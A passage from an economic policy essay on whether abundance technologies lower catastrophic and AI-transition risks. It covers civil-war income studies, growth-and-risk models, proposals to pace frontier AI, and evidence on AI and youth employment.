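| Linear utility | 53 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Leader also cares about share | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 20 per cent chance that the rival attacks and wins | 39 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Leader gives the growth a 10 per cent chance | 23 per cent | 19 per cent |

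Each row after the first changes only one assumption, so a leader who was ambitious, frightened and sceptical would be readier to fight than any single row shows.

### Income and civil war

No country has faced a thousandfold expansion, so the evidence comes from much smaller changes in income. Most of it concerns civil wars in poor countries. War damages economies, so researchers can't conclude that poverty caused a war just because the two occur together.

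Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to separate the effect of growth on conflict from the effect of conflict on growth. A war can't cause a drought, but a dry year hurts the economy, because farmers in the median sub-Saharan African country irrigate only 1 per cent of cropland. They used changes in rainfall to predict growth in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, then tested whether the predicted part of growth was related to conflict. A drop of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, since countries in the sample were in conflict 27 per cent of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 24 points.

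Two explanations fit the result. Armed groups may find it easier to recruit young men who have no other work, or a government short of money may be less able to put down a rebellion. The effect was about the same in richer African countries as in poorer ones, so the study provides no evidence that moderate prosperity protects a country when its income suddenly falls.

Ciccone (2011), in a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to the use of year-to-year changes in rainfall. Suppose a country normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain, gets 1,300 in one wet year and then returns to 1,000. Rainfall has fallen by 23 per cent, but there has been no drought. Using the amount of rain in each year instead, Ciccone found that conflict was more likely two years after a wet year, and not significantly more likely after a dry one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that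 bad harvests cause war. In newer data up to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that Ciccone had tested the effect of rain on conflict but not the effect of income. When they used rainfall levels to predict growth in the original data, lower growth still went with more conflict, though the result was only borderline significant. They also found that rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999, so their claim can't be tested with the later data. They acknowledged that new releases of the rainfall and conflict records differed enough from the old ones to change some results. Because the finding is so sensitive to the choice of data, it only weakly supports a general rule that income brings peace.

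Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, and they show that the source of the income matters. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) studied how world coffee and oil prices affected Colombia's civil war. When a world price changed, they compared municipalities that depended heavily on the product with those that didn't. Their data cover about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, according to an earlier draft. A single municipality has little influence on world prices, so local fighting is unlikely to have caused the price changes.

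The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that this led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks in coffee-growing municipalities than there would otherwise have been. Wages there fell too, so people gave up less income by joining an armed group. But higher income does not always reduce violence. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the oil region as well. Oil money had increased local government budgets, so armed groups had more to gain by seizing or extorting it. Dube and Vargas found the same difference between farm products and natural resources in six other sectors.

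The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó offered an explanation based on how much labour each product needs. Coffee takes many workers to grow and pick, so a higher price raises wages and draws possible fighters into ordinary work. An oil field employs few people, so a higher oil price increases what there is to steal without creating many jobs for those who might steal it.

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, tested this idea by combining the results of 46 natural experiments. Higher commodity prices had no detectable effect on conflict overall. But higher farm prices went with less conflict and higher oil prices with more, as the theory predicts. Higher prices for hand-mined diamonds and gold also went with more conflict. Mining them by hand takes plenty of labour, but they are small, valuable and easy to carry off. The oil result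 held up under both statistical methods. The farm result was strong under one but not statistically significant under the other, which allows the true effect to differ from place to place.

### From civil wars to rivalry over AI

These studies can't show whether the United States and China would compromise if they expected AI to make both of them rich. Miguel and colleagues excluded wars between countries, and Blair and colleagues excluded disputes between countries. The wage explanation, that a coffee picker might join a militia because he has lost his job, also has no obvious counterpart in a president's decision to start an arms race. And the studies measure the effect of income already gained or lost, whereas Drexler's argument is about income people expect.

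Nuclear powers also fear losing everything to a stronger rival much more than governments and rebels do. That fear could make leaders more careful, or quicker to act if they think they are falling behind. The civil war studies don't show which is more likely.

New wealth can encourage fighting when it is concentrated and easy to seize, and much of the wealth that AI creates may be of this kind. A data centre contains very expensive equipment and employs few people, and a thief can copy a trained model onto a set of drives. In these respects AI is more like oil than coffee. The comparison has limits, since a captured oil field keeps producing, while an army that stormed a chip factory would probably wreck it. But a government might still fight to stop a rival from controlling the factory. Household robots spread across millions of homes would be less tempting to seize.

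Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026) describes a barely controlled AI race between the two superpowers and reports little sign of an arms control agreement. Amodei had published his account of AI's enormous benefits twenty months earlier, so the prospect of plenty was already public. This counts somewhat against the idea that talk of abundance will calm rivals without further help, but it doesn't refute Drexler. He says that leaders must understand the prospect in advance, and they may not believe it.

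### Whether better crops could prevent a catastrophe

Plenty might also reduce conflict by removing one of its causes. In Forethought's crop example, less hunger means fewer wars, and so less danger of catastrophe. Each link is plausible, but multiplied together they give only a small reduction in that danger.

Suppose that better crops prevent 10 per cent of food crises, that food crises cause 5 per cent of the risk of war, and that war accounts for 20 per cent of all catastrophic risk. (These figures are invented, and probably generous.) The crops then remove this share of the total risk:

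0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

If the chance of a catastrophe this century were 10 per cent, better crops would reduce it to 9.99 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 800,000 lives on average. But preventing a tenth of the world's food crises would be a huge and expensive undertaking. A programme that directly cut the risk of war by one part in 200 would reduce catastrophic risk by the same amount.

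The second figure in the chain is the most doubtful. Food crises may well contribute to civil wars in poor countries, but the wars most likely to cause a global catastrophe are between nuclear powers, whose leaders are rarely short of food. If food crises cause only 0.5 per cent of the risk of war between nuclear powers, the benefit falls to 0.01 per cent.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Higher yields tend to lower crop prices, and Blair and colleagues found that lower farm prices went with more conflict where the crops are grown. If yields rise by 10 per cent and the price falls by 15 per cent, farmers' revenue drops by 6.5 per cent. Families who buy their food would be better off, but farm workers could lose wages, as Colombia's coffee workers did. A funder could reduce this danger by choosing crops that farmers mostly eat themselves. A much stronger reason to fund better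 crops is that hungry people would have more to eat.

### Plenty, or a credible promise of it

In Drexler's argument, leaders choose between fighting and sharing before most of the new wealth exists. Their choice depends on how much wealth they expect, how confident they are that it will come, and how much of it they think they will get. A funder using this argument should therefore ask whether producing more is the best way to change those expectations.

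The earlier example suggests that a leader's confidence in growth affects the threshold more than the size of the growth does. A leader who gives thousandfold growth a 10 per cent chance has a threshold of 19 per cent. If the growth were ten times larger but the leader remained as sceptical, the threshold would fall only to 18 per cent. If good evidence instead raised the leader's confidence in the original growth to 50 per cent, it would fall to 11 per cent. Forethought suggests that AI forecasting systems with strong records could help rival parties agree on what to expect. This might cost less than building the future they describe, though a government may distrust a forecast from its rival's AI system.

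Early abundance technology could help by demonstrating that plenty is achievable. A minister who doubts every forecast might be impressed by a factory in which robots build more robots. But one working factory would be enough for that, and speeding up a whole industry by a few hours or weeks would add very little.

Forecasts could also make rivals less ready to compromise if nobody has agreed how to share the gains. Suppose a country believes in the thousandfold growth but expects its rival to take all of it, leaving the country with half a unit if it stays at peace. Winning a war would bring it 1,000 units, and losing would take away at most 0.45. It would then fight with up to a 77 per cent chance of losing, compared with 23 per cent without the forecast. Guaranteeing it one tenth of the new total, or 100 units, would bring the highest risk it would accept back down to 23 per cent.

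A guarantee is hard to make credible, because a country that has become a thousand times richer may be too strong to punish if it breaks its promises. Rivals would need ways to check that each was keeping the bargain, and perhaps shared ownership of the factories and data centres, so that the weaker country didn't have to rely on yearly payments. Drexler recommends starting early with informal talks, draft agreements and contingency plans, which officials could take up once the growth became impossible to ignore. Analysts can do much of this work before any leader endorses it. It would also cost far less than building a robot industry, but companies have little reason to pay for it.

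## Whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

Rivals who agreed to share the wealth from AI could still lose all of it to an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody could control. Some economists think faster growth makes such disasters less likely, because a society gets through its most dangerous years sooner and can afford more protection. If they are right, almost any abundance technology would reduce transition risks, even if nobody designed it to. Others think faster growth brings dangerous inventions sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them.

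### Time spent in danger, and the speed of change

The hazard rate is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard for every year of a period gives the total risk:

total risk = 1 − e^(−sum of yearly hazards)

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous period lasts 100 years at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The hazards add up to 0.1, so the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts only 50 years. Whether that makes people safer depends on where the danger comes from:

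| What the yearly hazard depends on | Hazard at double speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stage that technology has reached | 0.1 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| The stage and the speed | 0.2 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| The stage and the square of the speed | 0.4 per cent | 18.1 per cent |

A stockpile of nuclear weapons fits the first row because it is dangerous every year that it exists. Economists call this state risk. The other rows describe transition risk, which comes from introducing new technologies. If every new technology carries the same small chance of disaster whenever it arrives, introducing them faster doesn't change the total risk. But if regulators can examine only five new technologies a year and ten arrive, the faster pace makes each one more dangerous.

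Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put all three cases into one formula:

hazard = constant × A^α × (speed of progress)^ζ × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of its possible consumption that a society enjoys. The society gives up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning risky methods of production. Setting ζ to 0, 1 or 2 gives the three rows of the table.

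The economists begin with a case where state risk is the only risk and society does nothing about safety. Speeding up all technology can't raise the long-run risk here, because society passes through the same stages but spends less time at each. If technology stopped advancing, a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of one is 63 per cent within a thousand years and over 99 per cent within five thousand. Going back to the technology of 1924 would be no safer, since people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

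This argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero and everything that affects it speeds up together. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen at any speed of growth. To see why the second condition matters, suppose the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, while safety measures divide it by the square of time. The yearly hazard then shrinks fast enough for civilization to have a chance of lasting. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, but safety measures still divide it by only the square of time, the hazard shrinks too slowly and a catastrophe becomes certain.

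A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That rate can still be lower than today's. In the 100-year example, suppose 0.08 percentage points of the 0.1 per cent annual hazard come from the stage reached and 0.02 points grow with the square of speed. Doubling the speed then cuts the total risk from 9.5 to 7.7 per cent, but quadrupling it brings the risk back to 9.5 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, the safest speed is half the present one. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, overlooks this possibility when it concludes from the paper that people can outrun risk.

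### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The example so far assumes that the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main contribution is a reason to expect it to fall even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last.

The reason is that the next dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly its value falls. In Drexler's logarithmic utility, γ is 1, so giving up 1 per cent of income hurts a rich society as much as a poor one. If γ is 2, it hurts half as much once income has doubled. Staying alive doesn't lose value in this way, so when γ is above 1, a richer society will spend a growing share of its income on safety. In the model, the hazard then eventually falls fast enough for long-term survival to be possible, which never happens when γ is 1 or less. Macroeconomic estimates of γ are mostly above 1.

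The hazard should therefore rise and then fall as a society gets richer, as pollution often does. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which starts in 1949 with γ at 1.5, the hazard today is about 0.1 per cent a year. It keeps rising until about 2049, when the society first finds it worthwhile to give anything up for safety. It then falls slowly. Their formula gives an eventual decline of about 0.4 per cent a year, and at that rate the hazard takes some 170 years to halve. The society's chance of surviving for ever from today is roughly 65 per cent.

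Bringing every technology in the world forward by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the earlier example, a $20 million grant brought household robots forward by about nine hours. If robots made up a thousandth of all technological progress (an invented share), the grant would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 1.5 billion. With eight billion people alive, that is worth five or six lives on average. Even if the model is right, this benefit is too small to justify a robotics grant on safety grounds.

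The prospect of future wealth can also reduce risk before the wealth arrives, because people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it now. When progress itself is dangerous, a society that responds well can make faster progress safer than it first appears. In the worst row of the table, doubling the speed raised the total risk to 18 per cent. With the simulation's values for γ and β, a society that was already balancing consumption against safety would respond by spending much more on safety, and the total risk would fall to about 6.4 per cent. However, people would have to consume 43 per cent less at each stage than at the old speed.

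It is hard to imagine a government asking for that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result depends on good policy, and that bad enough policy could reverse it. They also find that sensible policy doesn't change the figures in the table until a society starts giving things up for safety, which happens in 2049 in the simulation. Until then, the 18 per cent figure still applies. Actual governments seem to do less about safety than the model's planner. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on distant generations, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The model also has a single planner, whereas a country that fears its rival may refuse to slow down however rich it is.

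Safety spending is most effective when it protects against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works equally well whether ten laboratories or a hundred are doing risky experiments, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. If most safety measures are like the equipment, protecting against a burst of progress costs more, and the model is too optimistic.

### How much danger the gains could justify

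Growth might be worth having even if it raised the risk of catastrophe. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop, given that AI could bring great wealth but could also cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which the paper represents with the parameter γ.

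A simplified version of the choice shows why. (It is an illustration rather than Jones's own calculation.) People can take a single gamble on AI, which either kills everyone or permanently multiplies consumption. Suppose that a year of life is worth five times what a person consumes in a year, roughly the ratio that economists have estimated for the United States in 2019. If m is the number by which consumption multiplies, the highest risk worth accepting is:

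highest acceptable risk = gain / (5 + gain)

where gain = ln(m) if γ is 1, and (1 − m^(1−γ)) / (γ − 1) otherwise

| γ | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises a thousandfold | Consumption becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 per cent | 58 per cent | any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 15 per cent | 17 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 3 | 9 per cent | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |

If γ is 1, people would accept almost any danger for enough money, but if γ is 2, extra money soon does little for them, and even unlimited wealth isn't worth a one-in-five chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same pattern in a model where growth increases the danger up to some limit. When γ is above 1, the model's planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

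*AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, notes in its account of Jones's paper that longer lives are an exception to this caution. If AI doubled life expectancy, a person who cared only about living longer would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of dying now, whatever the value of γ. Medicine therefore gives a stronger reason to take risks with AI than cheap household goods do. But the calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

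The same arithmetic gives an argument for abundance from sources other than AI, because people who are already comfortable have less reason to gamble. Suppose that cheaper energy, housing and medicine made people three times richer without advanced AI. If γ is 2, a further tenfold gain from AI would then be worth a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 15 per cent without the earlier gain. If γ is 1, the acceptable risk falls only from 32 to 27 per cent. A government that weighed the risk on its citizens' behalf would take this into account, but a company racing for profit probably would not.

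*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online summary and extension of Jones's work, adds a third option, pausing, to the choice between using AI and giving it up for good. A coding error affected its original table of the best pauses. In the corrected results, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much people should pay to make AI safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. If the risk arrives over the next 20 years, a country could justify spending 5 per cent of its income every year to remove it, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of income was worthwhile even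 with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, in his March 2025 draft, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its income during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

One per cent of American national income is about $300 billion a year, some 3,000 times the roughly $100 million that Fist and colleagues estimate is spent on technical research on AI misuse and misalignment. This gap makes it hard to believe that governments already buy as much safety as the growth models assume. It doesn't prove that $300 billion would be well spent, because nobody knows how much safety the money could buy or whether there are enough researchers to use it.

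### Whether it matters which technology speeds up

General growth includes AI, and much of the disagreement over whether progress is dangerous comes from treating the two together.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that general progress has only small effects on the very long run. If everything happens a year sooner, people benefit for a while, but the society they eventually reach may be much the same. His argument is about progress as a whole. Speeding up only some fields could still have large effects, because it could change that society.

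Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2013 that slower growth would probably be safer. He thought that more money and more researchers can speed up the building of AI, but that making it safe takes long chains of thought that are harder to divide among many people. Growth would therefore help AI development more than safety research. His argument gives a reason to worry about growth in other areas, such as housing, only if that growth leads to more AI research.

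The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2024 that the value of faster progress depends heavily on how humanity ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, from a cause that progress doesn't affect, advancing progress by a year gives people an extra year at the highest level they will ever reach. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, people don't get that extra year, and humanity lasts one year less. Ord thinks we know too little to tell which is true, and suggests changing the kind of progress rather than its speed. His argument is the most useful of these to a funder because it shows why funders shouldn't focus on the average effect of all progress.

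Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, weighed the benefits of science for health and income against the danger that advances in biology will make pandemics easier to create. He found that the benefits probably outweigh the harm unless the chance of extinction is considerably higher than the most accurate forecasters believe. His calculation is mostly about biology, so it can support a faster search for cancer drugs without supporting faster AI development.

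Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, sees danger in science generally. He fears that people will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a global catastrophe. Some of these might be impossible to defend against. If so, they would break Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition that β must exceed α, under which a society can always make itself safer by spending its extra wealth on protection. Being richer wouldn't help, and the only remedy would be to leave certain branches of science alone. Yet Nielsen writes that he would probably leave this worry to future generations if superintelligent AI were not approaching. People have coped fairly well so far, but he worries about AI producing new dangers faster than they can respond.

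These writers disagree about progress in general, but none of their arguments gives much reason to fear cheaper housing or better cancer trials. The serious worries are about AI and some parts of biology.

### The calls to pace frontier AI

In 2026 Dario Amodei, whose earlier essay supplied the market argument, called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI. His reasoning, according to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is that slower gains in capability could provide another year or two for testing AI systems, understanding how they work and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, listed four ways to do it:

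- a temporary pause in improving frontier systems, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months old, for their own AI research
- a limit on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1 per cent a month, with outside assessors judging it

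All four apply only to frontier AI. The pause could make some services cheaper for a time, because computing power that would have trained new models would serve customers instead.

In Gan's model, slowing AI development raises some risks and lowers others. Existing AI systems are dangerous every month they are in use, and a slower schedule keeps them in use longer. But safety researchers keep learning in the meantime, which makes every later system safer. Computing power also keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow the original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the computing power this frees for safety research.

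In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe over 18 months. One policy that puts safety research first cuts the risk to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. The 75 per cent is the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a year's pause would cut the risk to about 40 per cent. The project had given that figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the model can show how the parts of the argument fit together, but not that a pause would work.

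A country that slows down alone might make the world less safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country whose rival is six months behind and learns mostly from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival needs about a year to catch up, because it soon has little left to copy. Some rules, including the monthly limit on risk, delay the leader mainly in the final stage, when systems are most dangerous, so the rival can catch up just as the danger peaks. In this scenario, those rules raise the world's overall risk of catastrophe even though they lower the leader's own chance of causing one.

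If both countries pause, they keep their relative positions, but each has to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. That gets harder as chips accumulate, because a country with more computing power can make a secret advance more quickly. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years. An agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China includes a pause of five years, much longer than either figure. Gan's results are illustrative and depend on assumed payoffs.

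### Whether abundance can grow without speeding up AI

If the main danger comes from AI, the safest growth would make people richer without speeding up AI. This is difficult because many abundance technologies use the same electricity, chips and engineers as AI.

In its appendices on AI tools, Forethought identifies three ways that work on a useful application of AI can affect the pace of AI in general. A success can speed up the whole field by attracting investment, but the work can also slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI research. Progress in automating one kind of research can also make it easier to automate another. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small for applications far from the core of AI research, such as tools for negotiation. These effects also apply to robotics, but technologies that supply AI with its physical inputs need separate analysis.

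| Abundance technology | What it shares with AI | Likely effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Electricians and builders, who also work on data centres | Little, perhaps slightly slower |
| Vaccines and cancer trials | Little equipment | Little |
| Power stations and power lines | Electricity, which data centres lack | Faster where data centres can buy the power |
| Chip factories | Almost everything | Faster |
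| Household robots | Chips and engineers now, possibly construction and laboratory work later | Slower at first, perhaps faster later |

Electricity is the hardest case because it makes almost every other good cheaper but has also become one of the main limits on AI. Microsoft has chips waiting for buildings with power, so a new power line to the right place will speed up AI. Supporting a household technology doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because if families insulate their homes and use less electricity, a data centre on the same grid can buy what they save. Where power is scarce, a programme's effect on AI depends less on what it produces than on who can pay most for the electricity it frees.

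In Gan's model, growth in computing power gradually undermines an agreement between two rivals to pause. A programme that made chips abundant would therefore shorten the time for which they could trust each other to keep to it.

The effect of robots on the risk of catastrophe is less clear. While chips are in short supply, those used in household robots can't be used to train frontier models. But a robot hand good enough to fold laundry might also assemble servers, and Nielsen expects that robots could gather scientific data faster and on a larger scale than people can. A robotics boom might also persuade investors to put more money into all kinds of AI.

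If growth brings AI forward even slightly, the added risk could outweigh growth's safety benefits. Suppose that the total risk from AI is 10 per cent and that, as in Gan's scenario, each month of safety research removes about 8 per cent of the remaining hazard. If AI arrived a month sooner, with a month less of safety research, the risk would rise by about 0.85 percentage points. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, bringing all technology forward by a year reduces risk by only about 0.07 points. A year's general progress would therefore raise the overall risk if it brought AI forward by more than about two and a half days, or about three and a half weeks if safety research is only a tenth as productive.

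The comparison combines two models that were not designed to fit together, and someone who thinks AI carries almost no risk can ignore it. Others might want AI sooner because they expect it to help against pandemics or war. But for a funder who wants to lower catastrophic risk and takes the danger from AI seriously, the comparison makes the choice of technology much more important than the amount of growth. Research on a blood test that shortens cancer trials would barely affect the pace of AI, while a faster permit for a power line might affect it a good deal if the electricity went to data centres.

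## Whether cheaper goods protect people who lose their work

Even a funder who avoided speeding up AI would have to expect it to eliminate some jobs. Supporters of abundance think it could soften these losses because cheaper goods would let people live on less, a richer economy would give governments more to tax and redistribute, and voters whose lives were improving might accept changes they would otherwise resist.

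Lower prices help people who lose their work only if they still have some income and the things they spend most on get cheaper. For a government to provide that income, it has to be able to tax whatever is growing and then choose to give the money to people without work. Voters may accept change if they share in the gains early enough, but a rise in average income does little for someone who has just been laid off.

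### What a smaller wage can buy

Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 35 on housing and 65 on everything else. (The figures are invented.) If all other prices halve but the rent stays the same, the things it used to buy now cost:

35 + 65/2 = 67.5

If the household's pay has fallen by a third, to 66.7, it still can't quite afford them. A rent cut of 3 per cent would close the gap. Larger changes in rent matter a great deal:

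| Rent | Other prices | Cost of the old basket | Largest pay cut the household could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Halve | 67.5 | 32.5 per cent |
| Falls by a fifth | Halve | 60.5 | 39.5 per cent |
| Rises by a fifth | Halve | 74.5 | 25.5 per cent |
| Halves | Halve | 50 | 50 per cent |
| Halves | Unchanged | 82.5 | 17.5 per cent |
| Doubles | Halve | 102.5 | None |

If other prices halved, a poorer household that spends half its income on rent could take a pay cut of only 25 per cent without buying less. Someone who loses their job is much worse off. If they used to spend 35 on rent and 65 on other goods, and unemployment benefit pays 40, they have only 5 left after rent. The prices of those other goods would have to fall by 92 per cent for them to buy the same amount. A person with no income could not buy the goods at any price above zero.

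Rents may not fall much, because zoning limits building in many cities and households may spend what they save on other goods bidding against each other for the same flats. However, Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's price reflects the building or its closeness to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy. City rents could fall if people no longer needed to live near their work, but during the transition, people looking for a job still have to live near employers.

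Household robots would do little for people who have lost their jobs. A robot would be an extra purchase and wouldn't make the things they already buy cheaper. They usually have time to do the laundry themselves but are short of money for the rent.

### When machines and imports made goods cheaper before

The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Real wages are adjusted for prices, so the 12 per cent already includes the benefit of cheaper cotton cloth. Labouring families spent most of their money on food, which the new machines did little to make cheaper, and much of the extra output went to profits. After 1840 wages grew faster than output per worker, which Allen attributes partly to investment paid for by those profits. Few people who were working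 in 1780 lived long enough to benefit from this growth. Other historians, notably Gregory Clark, estimate larger wage gains, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

An average also hides the losses of people whose work disappeared. In the early nineteenth century, many English farm labourers depended on threshing grain by hand for their winter income. Threshing machines took over this work, and from 1830 labourers in the "Captain Swing" riots smashed the machines and burned barns. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to trace where the machines had spread, and found that riots were about twice as likely in parishes with machines as in those without. To check whether the machines were a cause, they used differences in soil, since heavy soils suited wheat, the grain most worth threshing by machine. The effect was weaker where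 labourers could find other work, which suggests that new jobs did more to prevent unrest than cheaper bread did.

Chinese imports are a more recent test. They made clothes, furniture and toys cheaper for all Americans but destroyed jobs mainly in the places that had made them. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment to these imports. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government transfers rose by about $58 a person, while wage income fell by roughly $550 per working-age adult. The welfare system replaced only a small part of the loss, although the country could have afforded more. In later work the same economists found that the worst-hit places still had fewer people in work in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports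 levelled off.

Very capable AI and robots might cut the whole cost of living by half, which did not happen in either case. But both cases show that losses can be concentrated in particular places and last for decades, even while most people benefit.

### Whether AI is already taking jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could do or speed up.

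Young workers have fared differently. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Companies have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. Base pay has hardly changed. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while it has held steady or grown where they mostly use AI to help with their own work.

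Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The gap is also much smaller in national survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll records.

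Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and train, so companies prefer experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI, so if a study measures only one factor, its estimate may include the effect of the other. They analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered each factor separately, much greater exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared.

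The timing also counts against AI as the original cause of the decline in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Joshua Mask's study, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less, but it found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

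However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. They found the same pattern in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They think the disagreement comes mainly from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and job advertisements. The decline has also continued for more than three years since ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain as a return to normal after the pandemic. Both causes could contribute, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much each does.

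Recent graduates are struggling, whatever the cause. In the second quarter of 2026, their unemployment rate was 5.6 per cent and the share in jobs that don't usually need a degree was 42 per cent, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). But unemployment has also risen among young people who didn't go to university, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* suggests this means AI is probably not responsible for the weak labour market.

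The right remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is to blame, companies could train and supervise young staff better, and nobody would need a new welfare system. If AI is to blame, the problem may spread to older workers as AI improves. Ordinary unemployment insurance would do little for the people affected so far, because in the United States it generally pays only those who have already held a job.

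### Taxing whatever grows

If AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, tax revenue may grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is income from capital. (These figures are also invented.) The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, so it collects 26. Automation then raises national income to 120 but cuts wages to 36:

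tax revenue = 0.30 × 36 + 0.20 × 84 = 27.6

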